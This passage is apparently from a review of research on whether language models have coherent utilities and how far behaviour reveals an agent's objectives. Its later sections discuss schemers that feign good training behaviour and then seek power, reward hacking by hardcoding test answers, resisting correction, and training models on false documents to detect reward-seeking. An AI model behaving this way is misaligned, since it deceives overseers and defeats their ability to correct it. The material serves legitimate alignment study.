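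The fit was worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio inferior to both others. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with fixed utilities, the odds between the original two should stay the same. On an index where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. The order of preference was relatively stable even when its strength changed. So a ranking of portfolios may fit these models' choices even though no fixed set of logistic utilities does.

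Moral choices fit a single objective less well. Wasson and colleagues gave five models pairs of one-sentence stories, each showing a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. They built six sets of stories, graded by severity, and presented each in two orders, which made 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so their results contain no sampling error.

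In 36 of the 60 sets, some ranking of the seven stories matched the model's more probable answer for every pair. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability in every pair, and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets. Random choices would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time, because that is the share of possible patterns of 21 strict choices that contain no cycles. No ranking, and so no single utility, fitted the other 24 sets, though some may have failed narrowly because the test treats a probability of 51% as a preference.

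Averaging made the models look more orderly. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. For three of these four, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. The averages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fitted a mixture, although none of its individual sets did. Averaged choices can therefore fit an objective that none of the individual sets fit.

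The failures might mean that a model has several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven open-weight models and four tasks, two factual and two matters of judgement. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair repeatedly, under four wordings and in both orders. In one moral task, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Mixtures of up to five rankings often predicted held-out choices better than one ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes.

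The result for half-lives makes it harder to interpret these rankings as rival sets of values, because the question has a correct answer. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared city populations, two of its fitted rankings placed Denver third in the United States and the dominant one placed it 41st, although Denver is actually 19th. Confusion about facts can evidently produce the same pattern as conflicting preferences. Not every model needed a mixture, since one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks.

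### Whether the utility extends to new outcomes

A utility might fit a fixed list of outcomes and still fail when one of them changes slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the list that Mazeika and colleagues had used and turned each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, such as from a poor generator to an excellent one. They used another language model to screen out ladders with a doubtful order and kept 100. They compared every rung with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, in 16 model configurations.

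When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. A higher rung should therefore do at least as well as a lower one against any fixed statement. Ajayi and colleagues found that, on average, the win rate rose or held steady at every step up the ladder in only 59.5% of the ladder–statement combinations. The figure ranged from 10.1% for GLM-4.5 Base, a model without training as an assistant, to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

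Most of these failures were small departures from an upward trend. The closest non-falling curve explained 93% of the variation on average, and knowing the rung significantly improved predictions of held-out choices for 95% of ladders. A ladder fails the main test if it has even one small dip. If two neighbouring rungs had true win rates of 50% and 55% and the 20 answers were independent, chance alone would reverse their order about 32% of the time. Chance probably explains less here, because the experiment used the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable.

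A dip doesn't necessarily contradict the utilities of Mazeika and colleagues either, because their formula gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose a fixed statement has a mean utility of 0. A rung with mean 1 and a combined standard deviation of 1 beats it 84% of the time, while a higher rung with mean 1.2 and a combined standard deviation of 2 beats it only 73% of the time. The formula rules out a fall from above 50% to below 50%, but Ajayi and colleagues count a fall as a failure whether or not it crosses 50%. The statistical test that Chawla and colleagues used to reject a single ranking assumes that all options are equally noisy, so it could also reject a single ranking whose options differ in noise. However, their example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman contradicts both formulas.

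The ladders do weaken the claim that coherence comes with scale. With reasoning switched off, 25.3% of combinations had no fall for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for the larger Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4. With reasoning on, the figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, so Mini did best both times. Ajayi and colleagues also report much lower scores for religion and personal freedom than for questions of life and species, and suggest that this is because the models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. The comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species, which is too few to support that explanation.

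### Whether the utility guides action

In all these experiments the model only had to say which option it preferred. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities carry over from forced choices to free answers, but the situations were still hypothetical.

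In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required each model to do the task it picked, so that its choice had a consequence. They tested 20 models from ten providers. In one experiment, the models chose between 900 pairs of questions, drawn from 200 in the style of the website Quora. In another, they chose between 720 pairs of professional tasks, drawn from 180. In a third, they chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting words or inventing metaphors.

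The models showed clear preferences. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and they chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. On the Quora-style questions, more capable models produced cycles at a lower rate (correlation −0.67). The correlation weakened to −0.60 when Wang and colleagues left out the models that strongly favoured one position on the page. For the professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was −0.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

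Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. They are right about existence, since no utility over tasks fits choices made by position. But in those results, much of the improvement with capability may come from a decline in position bias, at least for professional work. More capable models also had stronger preferences, which means fewer accidental cycles among tasks they value almost equally.

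These experiments come closer than questionnaires to showing a utility that guides action, because the model's choice determined what it did next. They don't show that one utility covers everything a model does. Wang and colleagues fitted separate utilities to the questions and the professional tasks, and a model's choice of task doesn't show how hard it will work on it.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied effort in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund some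 outcome. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third.

A panel of three language models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and larger differences in utility did not produce one. The models writing the entries could do better, since entries written with a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not change the main result.

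Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. Someone who believes the models have such goals could reply that the experiment also tests a behavioural model. A preferred outcome gives an agent a reason to write better only if the agent believes the sponsor will pay and that extra effort improves its chance of winning. A model that treats the competition as fiction could rank the outcomes sincerely and still ignore them when it writes.

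This reply is less convincing because the models did not always ignore the promised consequence. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without any promise, even after the researchers removed refusals. However, safety training could make a model respond to any mention of harm, even if it doesn't believe the harm will happen. An experiment in which the model could check that the promised outcomes really followed would distinguish disbelief in the promises from indifference to the outcomes.

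If the models did believe the promises, their behaviour suggests that no single utility over these outcomes governs both their choices and their effort. An observer who allows any reward function can still fit both, with one reward for picking the higher-ranked option and another for writing equally well whatever the sponsor funds. But the observer can't use that objective to predict behaviour in a third kind of task, such as whether the model would break a rule to bring about an outcome it ranks highly.

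## Uniqueness: how many objectives fit the same behaviour

If one reward function fits an agent's behaviour, many others do too. Ng and Russell (2000) called this "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that formally introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. They assumed that the agent acts optimally and worked out which reward functions could explain what it does.

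Suppose an agent chooses the left of two rooms and stays there for good. If the rooms give rewards r_L and r_R per step, the observer learns only that r_L ≥ r_R, which half of all possible reward pairs satisfy. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives the left room 1 and the right room −1. An agent that likes both rooms but slightly prefers the left would then appear to hate the right one, because the wide margin comes from the selection rule and is not evidence about the agent.

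### Shaping, scaling and redistribution

Much of the ambiguity arises because reward can be moved between steps without changing the discounted total. Suppose an agent enters a workshop, which earns nothing, and then finishes a job there, which earns 20. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Adding 9 to the first reward and subtracting 10 from the second gives rewards of 9 and 10, and the total is still 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. The agent compares the job with its alternatives as before, so its behaviour doesn't change. But under the first reward function, entering the workshop is only a means to finishing the job, while the second also rewards entering it.

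This change is an example of potential shaping. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, the workshop has a potential of 10 and every other state has 0. Along any route, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every option open to the agent at the start therefore shifts by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also showed that, unless we know more about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve them is multiplying rewards by a positive constant.

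Multiplying every reward by 2 makes no difference to an optimal agent. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, it has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer can infer the scale of the rewards only if β is known. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) points out this trade-off in models of travel. The same review warns that adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves behaviour unchanged only when the agent can't affect how long the task lasts. For example, raising the reward from 0 to 1 per step gives an agent a reason to prolong its task.

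Behaviour can also be ambiguous when an action has several possible outcomes and the reward may depend on which one occurs. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut on which it breaks a vase one time in ten. One reward function gives 1 whether or not the vase breaks. Another gives 2 if the vase stays intact and −8 if it breaks, which averages 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. The shortcut has the same average reward under both functions, so we can't tell from the robot's choice of route whether its reward function penalises breakage. Moving reward between outcomes while keeping the average fixed is called redistribution over successor states.

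### What unlimited data leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what stays ambiguous for each kind of data, however much of it the observer collects. The data include choices an agent makes as it acts and comparisons in which someone picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. Developers often use human comparisons to train AI systems, and Mazeika and colleagues put similar questions to the models themselves in forced-choice tests. Here, noisy comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β.

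| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward function that remain undetectable |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping; redistribution over successor states |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Only changes to rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; changes to rewards for unreachable steps |
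| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | Positive scaling and changes to rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, further changes that preserve the order of the rewards |
| Preferences between gambles over complete runs | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete runs, plus positive scaling |

Optimal behaviour fits the widest range of objectives. The observer can choose any value for each state, set the rewards so that the observed actions achieve exactly those values, and make every other action worse by any amount. If the observer sees only the agent's actual runs, the rewards in states the agent never visits are even less constrained. The main constraint is that they can't be so high that an optimal agent would have gone to collect them.

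Noisy behaviour is more informative because the frequency of an agent's errors depends on how much value they lose. Suppose option A is worth 3 and option B is worth 1. A perfect optimiser always picks A, and would do the same if B were worth 2.9 or −1,000. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 picks A 88% of the time when B is worth 1, but only 52% of the time when B is worth 2.9. The logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in value, so the observer can calculate the difference from the frequencies.

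The same point explains why error-free comparisons can be less useful than noisy ones. Suppose a rater always prefers run A to run B and run B to run C. The three might be worth 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. In the first case B is better than a coin toss between A and C, and in the second it is worse. An agent that has to take risks needs to know which case holds, but can't learn this from an error-free ranking.

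This advantage depends on the noise having the assumed form. If the agent simply slipped 5% of the time, whatever was at stake, its errors would give no information about the size of the differences. Economists who use the same formula often don't regard the randomness as error. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), these economists assume that people choose optimally using information the researcher can't see. Under that assumption, an agent that picks B 12% of the time may have had a good reason each time.

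Even with the right noise model, a Boltzmann-rational policy contains too few numbers to determine the reward function. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count them. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function R(s, a) consists of 40 numbers, but a policy supplies only 30 independent ones, since the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers correspond to the values of the states. The observer can choose any values v(s), and exactly one reward function will then fit:

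R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Changing v amounts to potential shaping. The agent in this model also earns a bonus for acting unpredictably, so its values differ slightly from those of an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is nevertheless the same for both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general sets.

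Restricting the candidate reward functions can remove the ambiguity. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state rules out most shaping, because γΦ(s′) usually makes the reward depend on the action that led to s′. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which this restriction leaves only an additive constant unknown. But the restriction may also leave no reward function that fits the behaviour, as with the agent that prefers one of two identical buttons.

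### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. A Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines its reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Neither changes the ranking, so an observer who only wants to rank policies in the environment where they watched the agent has no uniqueness problem if the agent is Boltzmann-rational.

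An optimal agent's behaviour can fit reward functions that rank its unchosen options differently. If the agent always takes A rather than B or C, then A, B and C might be worth 3, 2 and −100, or 3, −100 and 2. Either reward function is good enough for someone who can train a new system to take A every time. If the new system sometimes takes its second choice instead, training it on the wrong reward function could be disastrous. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour leaves this sort of ambiguity in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

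Some practical uses require less precise knowledge of the reward function than others. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. This required a good ranking of routes, so two reward functions that gave the same ranking would have worked equally well. In games, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same responses to the other player, rather than trying to recover a player's exact reward.

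In Rawat and Rust's other, harder example, economists wanted to know what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so they couldn't rely on past behaviour under different taxes. Predictions like this depend on how people would behave in a changed environment, where the ambiguity about their objectives may affect the result.

For example, if the vase now stands where the delivery robot breaks it half the time, the shortcut is still worth 1 under the first reward function, but under the second it is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3. If a longer route is worth 0.5, a robot with the first reward function keeps taking the shortcut and a robot with the second switches to the longer route. Nobody could have predicted from the robot's earlier behaviour which route it would take.

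Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring differences due to shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour are at a distance of 1 from each other. Changing the discount factor does the same if the agent's actions affect what happens next.

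The theorem is less alarming if the observer can limit the size of the rewards. If the chance of breaking the vase rises from 10% to 11%, the value of the shortcut under the second reward function falls only from 1 to 0.9. It would fall to −9 only under a reward function that gives 101 for a clean delivery and −899 for a broken vase. The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the outcome. With rewards of the form R(s, a), redistribution is impossible and only shaping remains.

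### Watching the agent in a second environment

If two reward functions predict different behaviour in a new environment, watching the agent there can help tell them apart. Suppose the agent in the workshop example, where rewards of 0 and 20 were equivalent to rewards of 9 and 10, could instead take 12 immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, both versions of the job are worth 18, so the agent goes to the workshop. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first version is worth 10 and the second 14, so an agent with the first reward function takes the 12, while an agent with the second still goes to the workshop.

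Cao and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. The observer sees two policies, from environments with different discount factors or transition probabilities, and looks for one reward function R(s, a) that fits both. If the environments differ enough, either no reward function fits both policies or all those that fit differ only by an added constant. Some reward function always fits a single policy of this kind, so existence can fail only when there is a second environment.

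"Enough" means that adding a constant is the only shaping that goes unnoticed in both environments. This condition fails if the agent's actions never affect what happens next in either environment. Even when it holds, the environments can be too similar for the inference to be useful. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two versions of the workshop job are worth the same under the first and differ by only 0.1 under the second, so the observer would need very accurate estimates of the agent's policy. Cao and colleagues note that the inference is ill-conditioned in such cases.

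Inferring an optimal agent's reward function requires observing it in more environments. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh (cited by Cao and colleagues) show that an observer who can choose the environments can recover a state-only reward function up to scale and an added constant. More observations may not be enough if the agent doesn't discount exponentially, as the standard model assumes. People seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which can make them buy a gym membership and then not go. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) prove that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't even determine which policy would be optimal for them.

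All these results assume that the agent has the same reward function in both environments and that the observer knows what the agent believes about those environments. A robot that takes the shortcut half the time may be indifferent to vases or may believe they are unbreakable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats the agent's beliefs about the world as unknown too, and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty.

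### When the agent's rationality is unknown

The observer may also be wrong about how the agent turns its goals into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split this policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, a model of how the person acts on R, so that p(R) = π. If p is unrestricted, any reward function fits the policy, because p could produce π whatever the reward.

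Two chess players can make identical moves even though one wants to win and always chooses the best move for winning, while the other wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for losing. Let p be a behavioural model that maps a reward function R to a policy, and define −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the two players have the same policy. In a single Boltzmann-rational choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), which stays the same if both β and Q change sign.

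Watching the players in other environments can't help, because both explanations predict the same moves everywhere. But anyone who wants to give the players what they want has to know which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about a helper who knows nothing about the reward function. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

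Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that this preference doesn't solve the problem. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any explanation that fits also generates the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows π. Another is that the person's only goal is to do what π prescribes.
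2. Reversing the signs of both p and R takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.
3. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify every bias and its strength, for instance how far an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

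They prove the first two steps for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture. They support it by citing disagreements about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within one person over time, and the failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method for separating goals from mistakes. Preferring simplicity still fails if a program's running time counts as well as its length, because following π takes no longer than running π itself.

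The third step is the weakest. A reasonable explanation may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the policy, if the policy is complex because real goals and habits produced it. Similarly, physicists could in principle describe the universe as an empty beginning plus a law that lists every event, but they expect the true laws to give a shorter description. Armstrong and Mindermann's partial answer is that a reasonable explanation also determines which actions were mistakes, and nobody knows a short way to calculate that from the policy alone.

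The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Two explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit of program, so ten extra bits make an explanation about 1,000 times less likely. But the shorter program may have the wrong sign. Engineers often write controllers that minimise a cost function, and the same code describes a perfectly anti-rational agent whose reward function is that cost function. To describe the controller as a rational agent, the observer has to add a minus sign, which makes the explanation slightly longer.

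### Assumptions about minds and evidence from construction

People still regularly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about minds that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. One such assumption, that people do better than chance at getting what they want, would be enough to rule out the chess player who tries to lose.

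Other cases need stronger assumptions. Suppose someone buys a product only after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may be rational throughout and want products that have been advertised to them, or they may never have wanted the product and the advertisement overrode their judgement. Both explanations fit everything the person does, with or without the advertisement, and under either the person can be better than chance overall at getting what they want. An observer has to decide between the explanations to protect the buyer, but not to predict sales. Armstrong draws a similar distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance* between his approach and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Dennett attributes beliefs and desires to things to predict what they will do, whereas Armstrong wants to identify preferences to satisfy them.

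These shared assumptions developed among people and may not suit AI systems, but developers can inspect an AI system's construction as well as its behaviour. If the two chess players make the same moves but differ inside, those differences are evidence about their objectives. If they were also identical inside, they would respond the same way to every possible intervention, and it is hard to say what fact about them the observer would be missing.

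Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. Her cards make it very likely that she will win, but Bob's confidence suggests that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. An observer can't tell which from the call alone, but could by inspecting her decision procedure. It would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that is above 50%, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below 50%.

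This works only if the observer interprets the procedure correctly. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else, and a brain or a neural network has no labelled variables. In a comment to Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that turned it into beliefs, preferences and biases. Such a function would need assumptions about what counts as a preference.

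How a system was trained is also evidence, but it may not distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. For example, training that rewards winning at chess would equally reinforce two programs that have different objectives but make the same moves.

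## Different motives behind the same trained behaviour

Developers who train an AI system by rewarding its actions can't directly reward its reasons for them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) discusses which reasons this kind of training favours. It treats an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence the system's actions. A pattern is a motive for X if it favours actions that it expects to lead to X. This is only a way of predicting behaviour and implies nothing about mechanisms inside the system. A motive can be as modest as wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one.

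### How training selects motives

Their main example is a coding agent. In each training episode, its reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second AI system that judges the answer. To predict how strongly training favours a motive, Mallen and Shlegeris reason as follows:

1. Work out what a system with that motive would do in training.
2. Work out how much reward those actions earn.
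3. Since training strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, infer how much influence the motive will have on the system after its release, or deployment.
4. Adjust for anything else that makes some motives more likely than others, such as a tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns.

Suppose there are ten tests and one of them is faulty, so a correct program passes only nine. A system that wants only correct software passes nine. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of system that would pass all ten:

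- A reward-seeker wants high reward, so it satisfies the faulty test as well.
- A schemer has a goal that it can pursue only after deployment, such as producing as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It earns high reward now so that training leaves its goal intact.
- A patchwork (they call it a "kludge") has several narrower drives, such as passing whatever tests it finds and writing in a style that the reward model likes. Together these happen to earn full reward.

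Training gives all three the same reward, so it doesn't favour any of them. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian updating, in which evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them. If a reward-seeker was three times as likely as a schemer at the start, it is still three times as likely after 10,000 perfect scores. The system that wants only correct software becomes less likely because it keeps losing a point. Developers can remove this disadvantage by correcting the test, or by telling the system during training that they want every test to pass.

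The patchwork is the hardest of the three to rule out. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that a separate motive for each situation can reproduce any behaviour, just as an unrestricted reward function can. They expect varied training to make patchworks less likely, since a system with a general aim can do well on a new kind of task before it has developed a separate drive for it. But if developers use only a few scoring methods, one drive for each may be enough to do well.

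Other considerations might favour one motive over another, but they conflict. A single aim that applies everywhere is simpler than a patchwork of aims, though the patchwork may need less computation. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its goal, and training might remove this extra step because a reward-seeker does equally well without it. But there are many more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which seems to make schemers more likely. One commenter objected that such counting arguments are invalid unless they draw on what neural networks tend to learn. This is right, because a million possible goals add little to the probability of scheming if training almost never produces any of them.

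### Why the motives may diverge after deployment

A schemer earns high reward only while that helps it reach its goal. Once it has more freedom, it will probably try to gain power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. A reward-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict if nobody is calculating rewards any more. It might keep acting as though it were in training, particularly if developers sometimes train it on its work after deployment. A patchwork might behave much as before or unpredictably, depending on its drives.

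In a later clarification, Mallen applied this to reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Suppose two systems both write the expected test answers directly into their programs. One wants reward, so a more capable version might look for new ways to get it, including manipulating people. The other has only picked up the habit of copying answers into code, so it has no reason to try those other methods. Developers who see only the copied answers can't tell which system they have.

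Oliver Habryka had commented that the model ignores reflection, the process by which a capable system might reconsider its own goals. In the clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection could turn out to be the main influence on what AI systems want, and added that systems might also pass goals to one another, much as people do through culture. The model could therefore correctly predict a system's motives at the end of training but not after months of use. When another commenter raised a similar problem about systems that continue to learn after deployment, Mallen replied that the model can still apply if one specifies the moment at which one wants to predict the system's motives.

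The commenter also objected that knowing a system's type of motive doesn't tell developers much about whether it is safe. A reward-seeker might behave well because it expects further training if it doesn't, or it might try to seize control of the reward process. A schemer might be protecting good values. The commenter suggested that developers should perhaps aim for systems that behave the same way in training and deployment. Mallen answered that schemers are far more dangerous than the other types, and that even a schemer with good values would be worrying because it would resist correction. This is a good reason to identify schemers. Developers can check consistency without identifying any motive, but only in situations that have already occurred.

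### How much observation can recover

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) measured how well a classifier can identify an agent's motives and beliefs from its behaviour. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, play characters exploring a grid of squares. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". Starace and Soule assigned these profiles themselves, so they knew the right answers. They trained and tested classifiers on 10,338 games totalling 1.2 million steps.

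The classifiers identified the motive 98–100% of the time but the belief system 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Starace and Soule also express this in bits. Identifying one of nine equally likely belief systems takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and the classifier's answers supplied 0.52 bits. For the four motives, the answers supplied 1.95 of the 2 bits needed.

Observation alone was enough to recover the motives because they led to different actions. A character that wants wealth collects valuables, while one that wants speed takes as few actions as possible. But different belief systems often led to the same action. For example, a character may help a stranger out of kindness, because a rule requires it, or to keep a balance between good and evil. Cruelty has fewer explanations, and the classifier recognised chaotic evil characters 59.4% of the time but lawful neutral ones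 only 23.2%. Starace and Soule tried to get more informative behaviour by increasing the share of squares with a moral choice from 30% to 81% and recording the characters' questions. This raised the accuracy of an earlier type of classifier only from 19.2% to 23.0%.

A better classifier might score higher than 34%, so that figure does not set a limit on what behaviour reveals. It may also reflect how well Llama played the characters more than how much behaviour reveals about beliefs. In one of Starace and Soule's published examples, a warden offers a chaotic evil character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reports the abuse to the authorities. Yet their scoring system rates this action 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. If the assigned beliefs had little effect on what the characters did, no observer could have recovered those beliefs from the characters'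 actions.

The classifiers' near-perfect accuracy on motives depended on labelled examples from the same model. When other language models played the characters, the same classifiers identified the motive only 59–64% of the time and the belief system 11–22% of the time. Nobody has labelled examples of the motives that a system acquires in training.

The reward-seeker, the schemer and the patchwork are harder to tell apart than the four motives in the game, because by assumption they all behave the same way in training. More training records therefore won't help. An observer needs a situation in which they would act differently, and may have to create one.

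### Offering a reward for bad behaviour

In a proposed "honest test", developers truthfully offer a system high reward for doing something harmful or useless. For instance, they might give it full control of its own training inside an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The system knows that the developers may decide not to deploy it if it accepts. A reward-seeker should accept anyway because it wants the reward now, whereas a schemer should refuse because it needs to be deployed.

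Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some systems other than schemers would refuse too. It uses "fitness-seeker" for any system that wants to be selected by training and deployment, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as reward. One kind wants high reward for the whole episode. Another cares only about the discounted sum of rewards from its current action onwards. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, these two behave identically in ordinary use. The second may still be safer, since it would be hard to take over the world with a single action and the system might not cooperate with itself across actions. A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to be the system that does the work after deployment, so it would give up the reward in an honest test to avoid being rejected.

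Accepting the offer is therefore more informative than refusing it. A system that refuses may be a schemer, an influence-seeker or a system that does what its developers intend. It may also be a reward-seeker that doesn't believe the offer, since the test depends on the system trusting its developers not to interrupt it and train it to behave differently. Redwood Research considers distrust quite likely. Developers could build a reputation for keeping their word or train systems to believe them, but Redwood warns that both approaches might fail.

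### Teaching a model opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided relying on trust by changing what a model believes. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used a language model to write thousands of false documents, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos. The documents might say that the automated grader scoring OpenAI's models prefers a certain style of code. The researchers then trained a model on these documents and looked at the code it wrote. The documents never showed an AI system following the grader's preference, so the model had no example to copy.

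Changing one belief at a time didn't show which motive a model had. Suppose the documents say that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, to ordinary loops. A model that wants to please the grader will start using comprehensions, but a model that wants to please users may do the same because it infers that users like what the grader likes. Similarly, in an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it used them too.

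For this reason, Højmark and colleagues taught models that two parties want opposite things. One copy of a model learned that the grader wants comprehensions and users want loops, and another copy learned the reverse. If R is the proportion of programs with comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions).

A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means that it sides with users. If a model uses comprehensions 90% of the time out of habit, both rates are 90% and the difference is zero. Mallen and Shlegeris raise the possibility that training leaves a system wanting to help its developers but wrongly convinced that they want it to cheat on tests. The experimenter can test for this by teaching the model what its developers want.

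To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On four sets of coding tasks, the method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets. It was built from gpt-oss-120b, which already favoured the grader, and the extra training only partly reversed this.

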